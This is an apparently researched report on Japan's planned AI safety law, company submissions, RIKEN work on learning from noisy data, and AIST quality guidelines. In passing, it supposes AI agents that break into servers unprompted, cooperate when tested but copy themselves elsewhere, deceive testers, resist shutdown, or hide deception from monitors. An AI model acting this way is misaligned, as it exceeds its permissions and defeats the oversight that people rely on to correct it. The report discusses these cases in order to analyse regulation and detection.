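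A Japanese bank that builds an American model into its customer service would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider. The group thinks it reasonable for model providers to take the safety measures, and urges caution about imposing the same duties on everyone who builds on their models. People who use AI would not face penalties under the amendment, since criminal law and industry rules already cover much of what they might do with it.

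These tests suit models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can block dangerous requests. They suit open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 less well, because the developer can't block requests to copies that other people run. Members of the working group asked in October how the law should deal with open-weight models whose developer is unknown, but the outline's legal items include no special rule for them.

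### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers from publication.

Anthropic asked for the most regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The binding duties it proposed included reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, so that developers would need only one of each, and to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty.

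Google advised against a rigid approach and against any duty that applies before a company releases its AI. It wanted any mandatory incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan, and aligned with existing reports on cyber incidents. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its country or whether its models are open-weight.

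SB Intuitions, SoftBank's developer of Japanese language models, was more worried about fairness between competitors. It said that if the law failed to reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on the companies that took precautions in Japan. It also asked the government to demand only necessary information and to protect trade secrets.

All three have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic already has to deal with Californian and European law, so it would gain from common international rules. The outline meets several of the requests by covering foreign services, protecting trade secrets, and aiming for consistency with other countries' rules. Google's limit on incident reports would do the most harm to research on catastrophic risk. It would exclude cases where a model nearly helped somebody make a weapon, or broke out of a test environment without doing damage, although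 such near misses are often the only evidence before a disaster. The group's summary mentions reports of serious harm that has occurred, so near misses may go unreported unless officials know enough to ask.

### Misuse and unexpected behaviour

The outline names two kinds of danger. The first is the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or explosives. According to IT之家, companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. J-AISI already has tests for such refusals, which providers could use as a starting point.

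The second danger is AI that causes serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. IT之家 gives the example of a system that breaks into another company's servers unprompted. An agent told to collect data might do this if it found a security flaw and treated it as a shortcut. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help much, because nobody would have asked for the break-in. The provider would have to limit what the agent can access, monitor what it does and be able to stop it.

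Advice on such measures is voluntary for now. Two ministries plan to update the AI Guidelines for Business in March 2027 with measures for agents and robots, including minimal permissions and a way to stop them when something goes wrong (日本時事新聞, *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化*, 2026). The ministries intend to set out these measures separately for developers, providers and users.

Press reports present loss of control as a prominent part of the reform. IT之家, also drawing on Kyodo, expects the penalties to apply mainly to attacks and to frontier AI that gets out of control (*日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施*, 2026). The phrase "unexpected behaviour" is broad enough to cover a model that deceives its testers or resists being switched off, but it also covers ordinary malfunctions, which the published examples more closely resemble. None of the outline's legal items specifically requires a provider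 to test for deception or resistance to shutdown.

The law would also leave out some of the cases that alignment researchers worry about most, because it applies to providers of AI services that people use in Japan. For example, a company might lose control of a model in its own laboratory months before releasing it. Members pointed out in October that no rules covered development and experiments, and the outline would apparently leave most of that work uncovered.

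### What the government has yet to decide

The hardest open question is how capable a model must be for the duties to apply. European and Californian lawmakers set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. Members of the working group objected that developers will need less and less computation to reach the same ability, and suggested measuring abilities as well. J-AISI could measure them, but its two runs of GLM-5.3 showed how much a score can depend on the test settings. The government and the companies would have to agree on those settings before a legal duty could depend on such a score.

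The outline of 18 November doesn't specify the size of the penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison and on-site inspections, but the outline doesn't appear to support these figures. If the reported fine is correct, it would be lower than California's maximum of $1 million and far below the European Union's maximum of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company the size of Google, the order and the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

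On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, and Jiji Press reported that the government wanted to finish it early and submit it to parliament. Officials have yet to explain how they would enforce an order against a company with no office in Japan, or to settle what J-AISI's larger role would be. The bill, as outlined, would write that role into law but wouldn't require providers to give J-AISI their models before release. The ruling party had hoped providers would do this voluntarily.

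## How do RIKEN and university researchers make machine learning reliable?

RIKEN and university researchers mostly study how a system can learn correctly from imperfect data, such as unrepresentative, incomplete or wrongly labelled examples. This is a large part of trustworthy machine learning, the research on methods that stay accurate, fair and secure when data are poor, shifted or tampered with. Masashi Sugiyama's group at RIKEN AIP and the University of Tokyo developed its best-known methods before chatbots became common. Since 2025, researchers at the two institutions have applied the same mathematics to the human preferences that developers use to train language models. This helps a model learn what people prefer, but it can't show whether a capable model has learned an unintended goal.

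### RIKEN AIP and its director

Sugiyama has been a professor at the University of Tokyo since 2014 and director of RIKEN AIP since it opened in 2016, according to his RIKEN AIP staff profile, *Masashi Sugiyama*. Many of the group's papers therefore list both institutions.

The centre had more than 40 research teams in March 2026. It is productive by academic standards. RIKEN AIP's *Current Activities* (2026) counts 46 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and 34 at ICLR 2026, two of the main machine learning conferences. Sugiyama joined the board of a third, ICML, in October 2025. But these totals cover the whole centre, which also works on medicine, earthquakes, astronomy and music, so they are a poor measure of how much safety research it does.

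In April 2026 RIKEN AIP reorganised its teams into three groups. One develops AI for particular sciences and another works on robots. Sugiyama directs the third, the Mathematical Intelligence Group, which aims to make AI more reliable, interpretable and safe by working out the mathematics of learning. It was previously called the Generic Technology Research Group, according to RIKEN's job advertisement *Seeking a Research Scientist or a Postdoctoral Researcher* (2026). A brochure by RIKEN AIP (2026) lists the group's teams, including Sugiyama's Imperfect Information Learning Team and a small AI Safety and Reliability Unit under Hiromi Arai.

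### When training data differ from the real world

Suppose a firm trains a camera system on 990 photos of clear weather and 10 of snow, then installs it in a town where it snows half the time. Training adjusts the system to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Because so few of the photos show snow, mistakes in snow hardly affect the average, and the system may never learn to avoid them.

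Importance weighting corrects the average by multiplying the loss on each photo x by a weight:

w(x) = p<sub>test</sub>(x) / p<sub>train</sub>(x)

Here p<sub>test</sub>(x) is how common such a photo will be in use, and p<sub>train</sub>(x) is how common it was in training. Each snowy photo gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and each clear one gets 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.51. The ten snowy photos now make up half of the total weight, which matches the share of snowy weather in the town.

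Weighting works because each kind of photo counts in the training average in proportion to p<sub>train</sub>(x). Multiplying by the weight cancels p<sub>train</sub>(x) and leaves p<sub>test</sub>(x), so the weighted training loss equals, on average, the loss in real use. This requires the right answer for a given photo to be the same in training and in real use, an assumption that statisticians call covariate shift. The training data must also include every kind of case that the system will encounter. If the firm has no snowy photos, p<sub>train</sub>(x) is zero for snowy scenes and there are no losses to weight.

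Large weights make the method unstable. It is correct on average over many possible training sets, but the firm has only one. If one snowy photo has the wrong label, that mistake makes up 5% of the total weight, up from 0.1%. Replacing the ten snowy photos with ten others might produce a noticeably different system. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that, in an extreme case, the result may depend heavily on a single example. The firm also has to estimate the weights, which adds error.

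Sugiyama and others made the estimates more accurate by calculating the ratio directly, without first estimating the two distributions separately. But the true ratio can itself be enormous. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, noted that it can grow without limit even between two ordinary bell curves. Their remedy was to divide by a mixture of both distributions:

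p<sub>test</sub>(x) / (α·p<sub>test</sub>(x) + (1 − α)·p<sub>train</sub>(x))

This ratio can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, the weight of a snowy photo falls from 50 to just under 2. This is much more stable, but snowy photos then make up only about 3% of the total weight, so most of the correction is lost.

Another remedy, which Sugiyama and colleagues used in 2007, is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square root, for example, gives snow about 9% of the total. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that no single power is always a good choice, because the best one depends on things the user doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the data are.

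Weighting training examples is also difficult with deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern AI. Estimating weights for raw images is about as hard as classifying the images, so it helps to have a trained network summarise them first, but training that network properly requires the weights. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) first trained a network without weights and used it to calculate them, but this was only slightly better than using no network. They then alternated between the two steps. For each small batch of examples, the program chooses weights that make the training losses resemble the losses on a few examples from the real setting, then uses those weights to update the network. This method compared favourably with others on three datasets, though the user must first collect and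 label the few real examples.

The basic problem is still open. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes either that the density ratio has an upper limit or that the user knows the ratio exactly. The paper tries to do without both assumptions.

### Learning without negative examples

Sometimes a whole category of labels is missing. An email company may have confirmed spam and a huge unsorted inbox, but no messages confirmed to be harmless. The confirmed spam is "positive" data and the inbox is "unlabelled" data.

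Researchers including Sugiyama showed in 2014 and 2015 that a program can estimate its error rate from these two sets alone:

risk = π·E<sub>p</sub>[l(f,+1)] + E<sub>u</sub>[l(f,−1)] − π·E<sub>p</sub>[l(f,−1)]

"Risk" here means the expected loss of the program f. The symbol π is the share of spam in the inbox, E<sub>p</sub> is an average over the confirmed spam, and E<sub>u</sub> is an average over the inbox. The loss l(f,+1) counts an error when the program labels a message harmless, and l(f,−1) counts an error when it labels one spam.

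Suppose 40% of the inbox is spam, so π = 0.4. The program misses 10% of the confirmed spam and labels 45% of the inbox as spam.

- The missed spam contributes 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.
- Treating the whole inbox as harmless adds 0.45, because every message that the program calls spam counts as an error.
- Much of that 0.45 is real spam, which the program was right to catch. It catches 90% of spam, so the formula subtracts 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36.

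The result is 0.04 + 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.13, so the program makes mistakes on 13% of messages, missing spam on 4% and raising a false alarm on 9%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to label harmless messages.

The subtraction causes trouble when the program is a large neural network, which can memorise the confirmed spam and label nearly everything else harmless. If it catches all the confirmed spam but labels only 30% of the inbox as spam, the formula gives 0 + 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, which is impossible for an error rate. Training then pushes the number even lower, while the network gets worse at classifying new messages.

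The correction by Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, is short. The last two terms together estimate the false alarms, which can't be fewer than none, so the formula replaces any negative value with zero:

risk = π·E<sub>p</sub>[l(f,+1)] + max{0, E<sub>u</sub>[l(f,−1)] − π·E<sub>p</sub>[l(f,−1)]}

In the example, the estimate becomes 0, and the network gains nothing by labelling more of the inbox harmless. If this part turns negative for a batch of examples during training, the program takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising.

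Kiryo and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The training risk fell below zero with the old formula, and the network did worse on new digits than one trained on a few labelled examples of both even and odd digits. The network trained with the corrected formula did best of the three. In larger tests on four datasets, the corrected method outperformed ordinary training with limited negative data on three and was about equal on the fourth.

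The method needs an accurate value for π. When the researchers supplied values up to 20% too high or too low, the low values hurt the results more, and on some datasets a slightly high value improved them. The labelled positives must also be a random sample of all positives. If the company has confirmed only the crudest spam, the program's estimate of how much spam it catches will be too high.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) says the two formulas and related work "revolutionized the field". Researchers are still adapting the formulas, and this paper does so for data where one class is much larger than the other. RIKEN has also used learning from positive and unlabelled data to remove noise from sound recordings. That project is on the Japan AI Safety Institute's 2025 list of safety initiatives.

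### When many labels are wrong

A large network can eventually memorise even wrong labels, but it usually learns the correct ones first because they follow simpler patterns. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) used this delay to filter out wrong labels.

They trained two networks with the same design but different random starting values. From each batch of examples, each network selects those on which its loss is smallest, because their labels are probably correct, and passes them to the other network, which learns only from that selection. Both networks start by using all the examples. Over the first ten passes through the data, the program discards a growing share of them, until that share equals the share of wrong labels. A single network that selected its own examples would tend to reinforce its mistakes. Two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out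 some of the other's.

The researchers added errors to the labels in three standard image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photos, in 10 and 100 classes. With "pair" errors, all the mislabeled images in a class get the same wrong label, as when a worker confuses two similar animals. With "symmetric" errors, the wrong labels are spread evenly over all the other classes. The researchers trained each network for 200 passes, repeated every experiment five times and tested on images with correct labels. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over the last ten passes.

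| Images and wrong labels | Standard training | F-correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45% pair | 56.52% | 0.24% | 80.88% | 87.63% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.50% | 6.61% | 58.14% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.87% | 59.83% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.25% | 84.55% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 31.99% | 1.60% | 31.60% | 34.81% |
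| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 47.55% | 61.87% | 52.13% | 54.23% |

MentorNet, in the version tested here, uses one network that selects its own examples. F-correction estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class and corrects for it. Co-teaching helped most on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair errors, where it beat MentorNet by more than 14 points. With only 20% wrong labels, F-correction did better than co-teaching. On CIFAR-100 with pair errors, co-teaching gained less than 3 points over standard training.

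Han and colleagues gave the program the number of wrong labels, and its accuracy depended heavily on how many examples it discarded. On MNIST with pair errors, accuracy was 87.63% when the program discarded as many examples as there were wrong labels, and 66.74% when it discarded half as many. Discarding 25% more examples than there were wrong labels raised accuracy to 97.89%, but discarding 50% more lowered it to 69.47%. A company would have to estimate the right number to discard, for example by checking a sample of labels. Rare examples also tend to have large losses, even if their labels are correct, so Co-teaching might discard the snowy photos that importance weighting would emphasise.

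### Attacks, privacy and fairness

Attackers can create bad inputs deliberately, for example by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the system gives a different answer. In the mid-2010s Takeru Miyato and colleagues developed virtual adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to such changes. For each input x, the program searches within a small distance for the change r that most alters the model's answer. It then adjusts the model so that its answers to x and x + r become more similar. The method compares these answers with each other and needs no correct label, so it also works on unlabelled data. Researchers have often used it to train models when labels are scarce. It protects only against changes about as small as those used in training, and it doesn't detect when a model gives the same wrong answer to both x and x + r.

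RIKEN researchers have since worked on cleaning inputs after an attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute's list includes a 2024 method that adapts an existing image-generating model to remove the attacker's changes before the main system processes the image. The method is also meant to work against unfamiliar attacks.

RIKEN's work on privacy and fairness is closer to everyday use of AI. In 2022 researchers published a way to investigate how much personal information voice-assistant apps collect. These apps run on remote computers, so outsiders can't inspect their code. The researchers instead analysed conversations with the apps and the data traffic behind them, in Japanese and English. They concluded that the handling of personal information was less clear in these apps than on smartphones.

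In a 2024 study, an AI system trained to make fair decisions coached people on their own decisions. Several participants doubted that the system was fair, but the coaching still led people to reflect on their biases and change their criteria. Arai's unit works on privacy and fairness, and Jun Sakuma leads a separate RIKEN team on security and privacy.

### From image labels to human preferences

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. These judgements are also labels, and many are wrong. A tired rater may click the wrong answer, or a biased one may always favour a well-known company's product. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the group's methods for wrong labels to this problem.

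The researchers first dealt with one-sided mistakes. Suppose the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and raters always judge these pairs correctly but get half of the others wrong. Swapping the two answers in a pair only reverses the label, so the order carries no information. Shuffling the order makes the error rate the same whichever answer comes first, at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

The next step uses a "symmetric" loss. Let z measure how strongly the model agrees with the correct judgement. For a symmetric loss, l(z) + l(−z) always equals the same constant K. If a share ε of the judgements is wrong, the average loss is

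(1 − ε)·l(z) + ε·l(−z) = (1 − 2ε)·l(z) + ε·K

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.8·l(z) + 0.1·K. The mistakes scale down the loss and add a constant, but they don't change which model has the lowest loss. This holds if fewer than half of the judgements are wrong. Nishimori and colleagues also proved that a model can improve if its training puts the answers in the right order, even if the scores are inaccurate. Their experiments with digits and language models supported the method.

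*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) presents a way to learn from people's preferences without assuming that each answer has a single score. Most training methods use such scores and assume that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between them. But a majority may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Higuchi and Suzuki instead take a collection of answers that people liked and a collection that they disliked, which need not be paired, and estimate how much more common each answer is in one than in the other. Suzuki, who leads a RIKEN team on deep learning theory, also co-wrote the 2011 paper on density ratios.

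Higuchi and Suzuki proved that with enough data the model converges on the distribution of answers that people like. In tests, their method matched or outperformed two other methods that don't need pairs, and nearly matched or outperformed a popular one that does. But the proof assumes that people like the same share of the original model's answers to every question. A model that is good at recipes and bad at legal advice would violate this assumption.

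*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), by researchers at the telecommunications company NTT, reports that the ratio used in the new method often grows without limit and makes training unstable. The paper's solution is to compare the liked answers with a mixture of liked and disliked ones. This is essentially the 2011 remedy for the same problem, applied to language models.

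### Does this work help with alignment?

Alignment depends partly on people telling a model what they want, and these methods make those wishes clearer when raters are careless or biased, or don't behave as a simple theory predicts. A model trained on preference data with fewer errors should be closer to its designers' intentions.

But the methods assume that the correct labels, once recovered, describe what the designers want. Nishimori and colleagues explicitly assume that if one answer is truly better than another, raters will prefer it more than half the time. If most raters instead prefer flattery to an honest correction, those who prefer the correction look like noise, and filtering them out would train the model to flatter more consistently. More data wouldn't help Higuchi and Suzuki's method either, since it would only bring the model closer to what people like.

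Research on shifted data seems more relevant to loss of control, because the fear is that a system will behave well in training and differently after release. For example, an agent might cooperate whenever it recognises a test but copy itself elsewhere once it has real access to a company's servers. If its training data contain no cases of real access, p<sub>train</sub>(x) is zero for those cases and importance weighting can't be used. Even if the data did include them, a low loss would show only that the agent had given the right answers, which it might have done just to pass the test. Robustness has the same limitation, because a model that resists every small change to its input can still pursue the wrong goal, and robustness may make it do so more reliably.

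A theory that predicted which goals a model would acquire in training would be much more useful. The Mathematical Intelligence Group may eventually contribute to such a theory. RIKEN AIP says in its brochure that researchers only partly understand how today's large models learn, and the group wants to find the principles behind this learning. So far this is an ambition, and the papers on preferences take the goal as given.

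Monitoring might be a more immediate use. A company with a few confirmed cases of agents deceiving their users and millions of unchecked records has the kind of data that Kiryo and colleagues studied, and could train a detector without certifying any record as honest. But the formula requires a random sample of all deception, and the confirmed cases would include only deception that somebody had caught. The better an agent was at hiding what it did, the less the company could trust the detector's estimated error rate.

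## How do Japanese electronics firms check the quality of AI systems?

Japanese electronics firms check an AI system much as they check their other products. They decide what it is for, work out how it could cause harm, and collect evidence that it performs well enough where people will use it. A guideline from AIST, the national industrial research institute, adapts this process to systems that learn from data. The process works best for a product with a single purpose, such as a camera that detects pedestrians. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has so many uses that nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

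### From the factory to machine learning

Toshiba's president, Taro Shimada, explained to a government committee in 2022 why the quality of AI systems is hard to assure. Toshiba's slides, *東芝が考えるAI品質保証について* (2022), define quality assurance as confirming and demonstrating that a product meets the required performance. This is difficult with AI because no system is right every time, and engineers often can't tell why a system gave a particular answer. Conditions may also change after launch. A face-recognition system that is shown someone missing from its training data may pick the closest match.

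Machine learning lacks the written specification that testers of ordinary software rely on. 込山 and 向山 of NEC explain in *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング* (2022) that the specification is only implicit in the examples developers supply. They map SQuaRE, the international family of software quality standards, onto AI. Kuwajima and Ishikawa, working at the car-parts maker DENSO and NII, had addressed the same problem in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019). They noted that AI brings new requirements, such as fairness and explainability.

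Engineers from companies and universities formed the QA4AI consortium in 2018 and published its first guideline a year later. The guideline has five headings: the data, the model's robustness, the system as a whole, how quickly the team can respond to problems, and what the customer expects. It includes customer expectations because if a customer expects perfection, the developers must either build a much better system or discuss those expectations frankly. Separate chapters cover particular products, such as self-driving cars and smart speakers.

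### Three layers and a set of levels

AIST published the first edition of its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in June 2020. NEDO funded the work, and experts from companies and universities sat on the committee. The guideline is voluntary, but a client can write it into a contract, and a supplier can use it to estimate hours and price.

In the fourth edition (2023), AIST separates three layers of quality. Quality in use is what people get from the whole product. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't hit obstacles in the conditions it is meant for. External quality is what the machine-learning component must contribute, such as recognising objects in all expected weather, day and night. Internal quality is what developers can measure or build in, such as enough night scenes in the training data. AIST lists 14 internal qualities in five groups.

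| Group | Qualities | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and data design | 3 | Has it understood the problem and listed the situations the system will meet? |
| Data | 4 | Are there enough examples of each situation, in sensible proportions and with correct labels? |
| Trained model | 3 | Is the model right on test data and steady on unfamiliar data? |
| Software | 2 | Do the programs that train and run the model work properly? |
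| Operation | 2 | Does somebody monitor the system, and does its quality last? |

The company also sets a level for each external quality, and higher levels require more evidence. Safety has seven levels, from 0 to 4 with extra levels at 0.1 and 0.2. Performance, fairness and privacy have three each. Security has no levels because its purpose is to protect the other qualities. Level 0 is sometimes right for fairness, because a machine that looks for damaged parts, for example, shouldn't get worse at finding one kind of crack just to treat all cracks equally.

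### A pedestrian camera, step by step

Suppose a company makes a light delivery cart that uses a camera to detect pedestrians and stop. The company concludes that if the cart fails to see someone and hits them, the worst likely result at its weight and speed is a minor injury. In AIST's table, this risk corresponds to safety level 1 if nobody can intervene, 0.2 if a supervisor can stop the cart in time, and 0.1 if a person must always confirm or control what it does. If a heavier vehicle could seriously injure someone and nobody could intervene, the company would first have to apply IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

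At level 1, the company must study earlier work on similar products and trace possible accidents back to their causes. It then lists the conditions that matter, which might be two times of day, six kinds of weather, four kinds of pedestrian (including children and wheelchair users) and three degrees of visibility, from fully visible to mostly hidden. These combine into 144 kinds of scene. Real systems can have ten or more such attributes and up to a million combinations. The company may remove combinations that can't happen, such as summer snow in Tokyo, but must keep rare ones, such as spring snow.

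AIST shortens the list with a method from software testing called "pairwise coverage", which requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one kind of scene, such as night with fog or fog with a child. For the cart, 24 well-chosen kinds of scene are enough, but they might not include a child in fog at night. If the company considers such combinations dangerous, it can require every set of three values to occur together, which takes 72 kinds of scene.

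Each kind of scene needs enough images, and those images must also vary in ways the list doesn't specify. If all the foggy pictures come from one street, the network may learn features of that street instead of fog. In AIST's example, if an event happens once in a million cases and training requires 100 examples of it, a dataset that kept its natural frequency would need 100 million examples. The cart's makers would therefore collect extra pictures of snow, even though this may make the camera slightly worse in ordinary weather. A shop that forecasts its sales might instead favor accuracy on ordinary days, since one or two snowy days a year hardly affect its profits. The people who label the images also need written rules for cases such as whether a person mostly hidden behind a van counts as a pedestrian.

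The company then tests the camera on images it kept out of training, and checks the results for each kind of scene as well as the average. If the camera finds the pedestrian in all of 300 independent images of one kind, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such pedestrians. Testing 24 kinds of scene this way takes 7,200 images, and testing 72 kinds takes 21,600. After the launch, staff monitor the cart and check that updates don't make it worse.

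If the cart later hits somebody, an investigator can follow the records from the hazard to the scene, the images and the test result, and find the step that failed. This is the approach's main strength, but it helps least at the higher safety levels, where failure would be worst. AIST has yet to decide what extra analysis and data coverage to require from level 2 upwards. At levels 3 and 4 it sets no criteria and advises companies to rethink the design of the whole system.

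### Repairing a trained network

If the tests show that the camera often misses wheelchair users, engineers usually retrain the network with more pictures of them. But retraining may also make the network fail on images it used to get right, which software engineers call a regression. Fuyuki Ishikawa of NII and engineers at Fujitsu have developed a repair method that changes only a small part of the network.

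*NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) used the record of a network's training to find images that the network had once classified correctly but later got wrong. It then changed only the weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) that affected its answers on those images. Repairing a network that mistook cats for dogs broke fewer than 2% of its correct answers. Retraining generally repaired more errors but also broke more correct answers.

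Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried a simpler version on 10,186 car images that Fujitsu had collected with security uses in mind. Their program generates many candidate repairs and gives each a score. Leaving out the terms for training loss, the score is

repaired errors / all target errors + α × (answers still correct / correct answers sampled)

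The number α sets how much a broken answer counts. With α = 6 and a sample of 500 correct answers, each broken one counts for 6/500 = 0.012. The team doubled the sample to 1,000, which should have helped protect correct answers, but more of them broke, probably because each one then counted only half as much.

The team tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times. In one experiment, on images of the fronts and backs of cars, they repaired some errors without breaking any correct answers in that group. On images of partly hidden cars, they maintained overall accuracy but broke some correct answers. When they allowed no correct answers to break in either the training or the test images, they could repair only one image or none.

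This is awkward for suppliers because, as Nakagawa and colleagues explain, many customers aren't IT experts and expect an AI system to meet the same requirements as ordinary software. A supplier can show that known problems are fixed and that the system still handles the images it got right before, but it can't guarantee the same for new images.

### Testing for fairness

To check whether a camera works equally well for everybody, a firm needs pictures of many different people. Developers have usually taken them from the internet without asking. Sony AI instead recruited nearly 2,000 people from more than 80 countries and areas, who agreed to the use of their pictures, according to its *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). The resulting Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has over 10,000 images. Alice Xiang, who led the project, is also Sony Group's head of AI governance, according to AIhub's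 *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025).

Xiang's team published the work in *Nature* in November 2025. They compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. Its participants gave more information about themselves, so testers can look for more kinds of bias. But it averages only about 25 people per country, too few to show how well a camera recognises elderly women in one country, for example. The team also found the dataset difficult and expensive to make, so smaller firms are more likely to use it than to build their own.

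Hitachi's work is harder to measure. In 2021 it adopted ethical principles for AI that include fairness and safety, but such principles don't show how well a product performs.

### Standards and outside checks

A Japanese exporter gains little from a careful quality process if foreign customers don't recognise it. The main international forum for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the two big standards organisations. Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan was the first head of its working group on use cases. The committee covers some of the same subjects as AIST. For example, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and other parts of the series cover red teaming and generative systems.

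The government wants a larger role, and *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (鶴岡, 2025) sets out the economy ministry's plans. AIST is to develop tools and test data for AI safety, turn the results into criteria, and lead international standard-setting. The ministry hopes to build on Japan's strength in robots and other machines. J-AISI's part includes work on conformity assessment, which means checking a product or an organisation against a standard.

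A company can do this check itself and declare that it conforms, or ask an independent body to do it. AIST designed its guideline to support both, though it describes independent assessment as a future step. The EU's AI law is due to require conformity assessment for high-risk AI, so exporters have a commercial reason to prepare. An outside assessor would probably find it easier to confirm that a company had recorded its analysis than to judge whether the analysis was right. In the cart example, an assessor could count the foggy images in minutes, but would need to know a lot about carts to notice that the company hadn't considered low winter sun.

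### Products with no fixed use

AIST points out the main limit of its own method in its 2025 guideline on generative AI, *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン*. Developers of an ordinary machine-learning model know what it is for and can set quality goals, but developers of a large language model can't decide its final use. The firms that build products with a large language model have no part in its basic training. A model that may write a poem, a contract or a computer virus has no equivalent of the cart's 144 scenes.

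Clear pass criteria are also harder to define for free text. *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), by the industry group AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, calls this the biggest problem in using language models. Checking the answers may become harder still as models improve. The fourth edition of AIST's older guideline excludes problems for which the builders can't supply the right answer, such as choosing moves for a game program that plays better than they do. Alignment researchers worry that in more serious work, too, people may no longer be able to tell whether an AI's answer is good.

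The guideline's defenders reply that a product has a specific use even if the model inside it doesn't. A July 2025 presentation (AIST, 2025) gives three pieces of advice: set quality goals according to the use, build quality in outside the model, and choose models whose developers disclose enough about them. For example, a hotel that puts a language model into its booking service can list what guests will ask, block other requests, filter the answers and prevent the model from issuing refunds without staff approval. Most of the procedure for the cart then applies to the booking service too.

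The reply is convincing for the hotel but much less so for a general assistant or an agent that can use many tools, because blocking unexpected requests would remove most of their value. The reply also depends on the model's supplier. In *機械学習品質マネジメントにおけるAIの新潮流への対応*, an annex to the older guideline, AIST acknowledges that product makers need information that only the model's developer has, such as the nature of the training data. A small Japanese firm can choose another supplier, but it can hardly make a large American supplier disclose more. In March 2026 the industry group published *AI品質合意フレームワーク解説書*, a framework with requirement sheets that help companies along the supply chain agree on quality.

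AIST doesn't present its method as an answer to catastrophic risk. The 2025 guideline does not cover malicious use in detail, on the grounds that voluntary advice has no effect on people who mean harm. That is true of attackers, but model providers could still follow advice on how to stop them. AIST discusses loss of control only in general terms, as one of several effects that AI might have on society as it spreads, and the section on agents is less than a page long. *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) extends the series to models that combine text with images and other kinds of data.

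## How do universities and national institutes study the safety of large language models?

Japanese researchers study the safety of language models in two main ways. Some examine a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its answers. Others write risky questions in Japanese, train models to answer them safely and test how well the training worked. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) does both. Most of this work concerns harmful, biased or false answers. Neither NII nor NICT, the national communications laboratory, lists deception or loss of control as a separate theme in its main plans for language models.

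### Two sessions in one afternoon

On 29 May 2025, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence held two consecutive sessions on these subjects at its annual conference. The title of the first translates as "Safety measures for large language models: with great power comes great responsibility". Its nine organisers included Akiko Murakami, the director of J-AISI, Satoshi Sekine of NII and a researcher from NICT. One of the talks was by Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues (2025), who work at IPA, J-AISI, NII, the University of Tokyo, the insurer Sompo Japan and the company SherLOCK.

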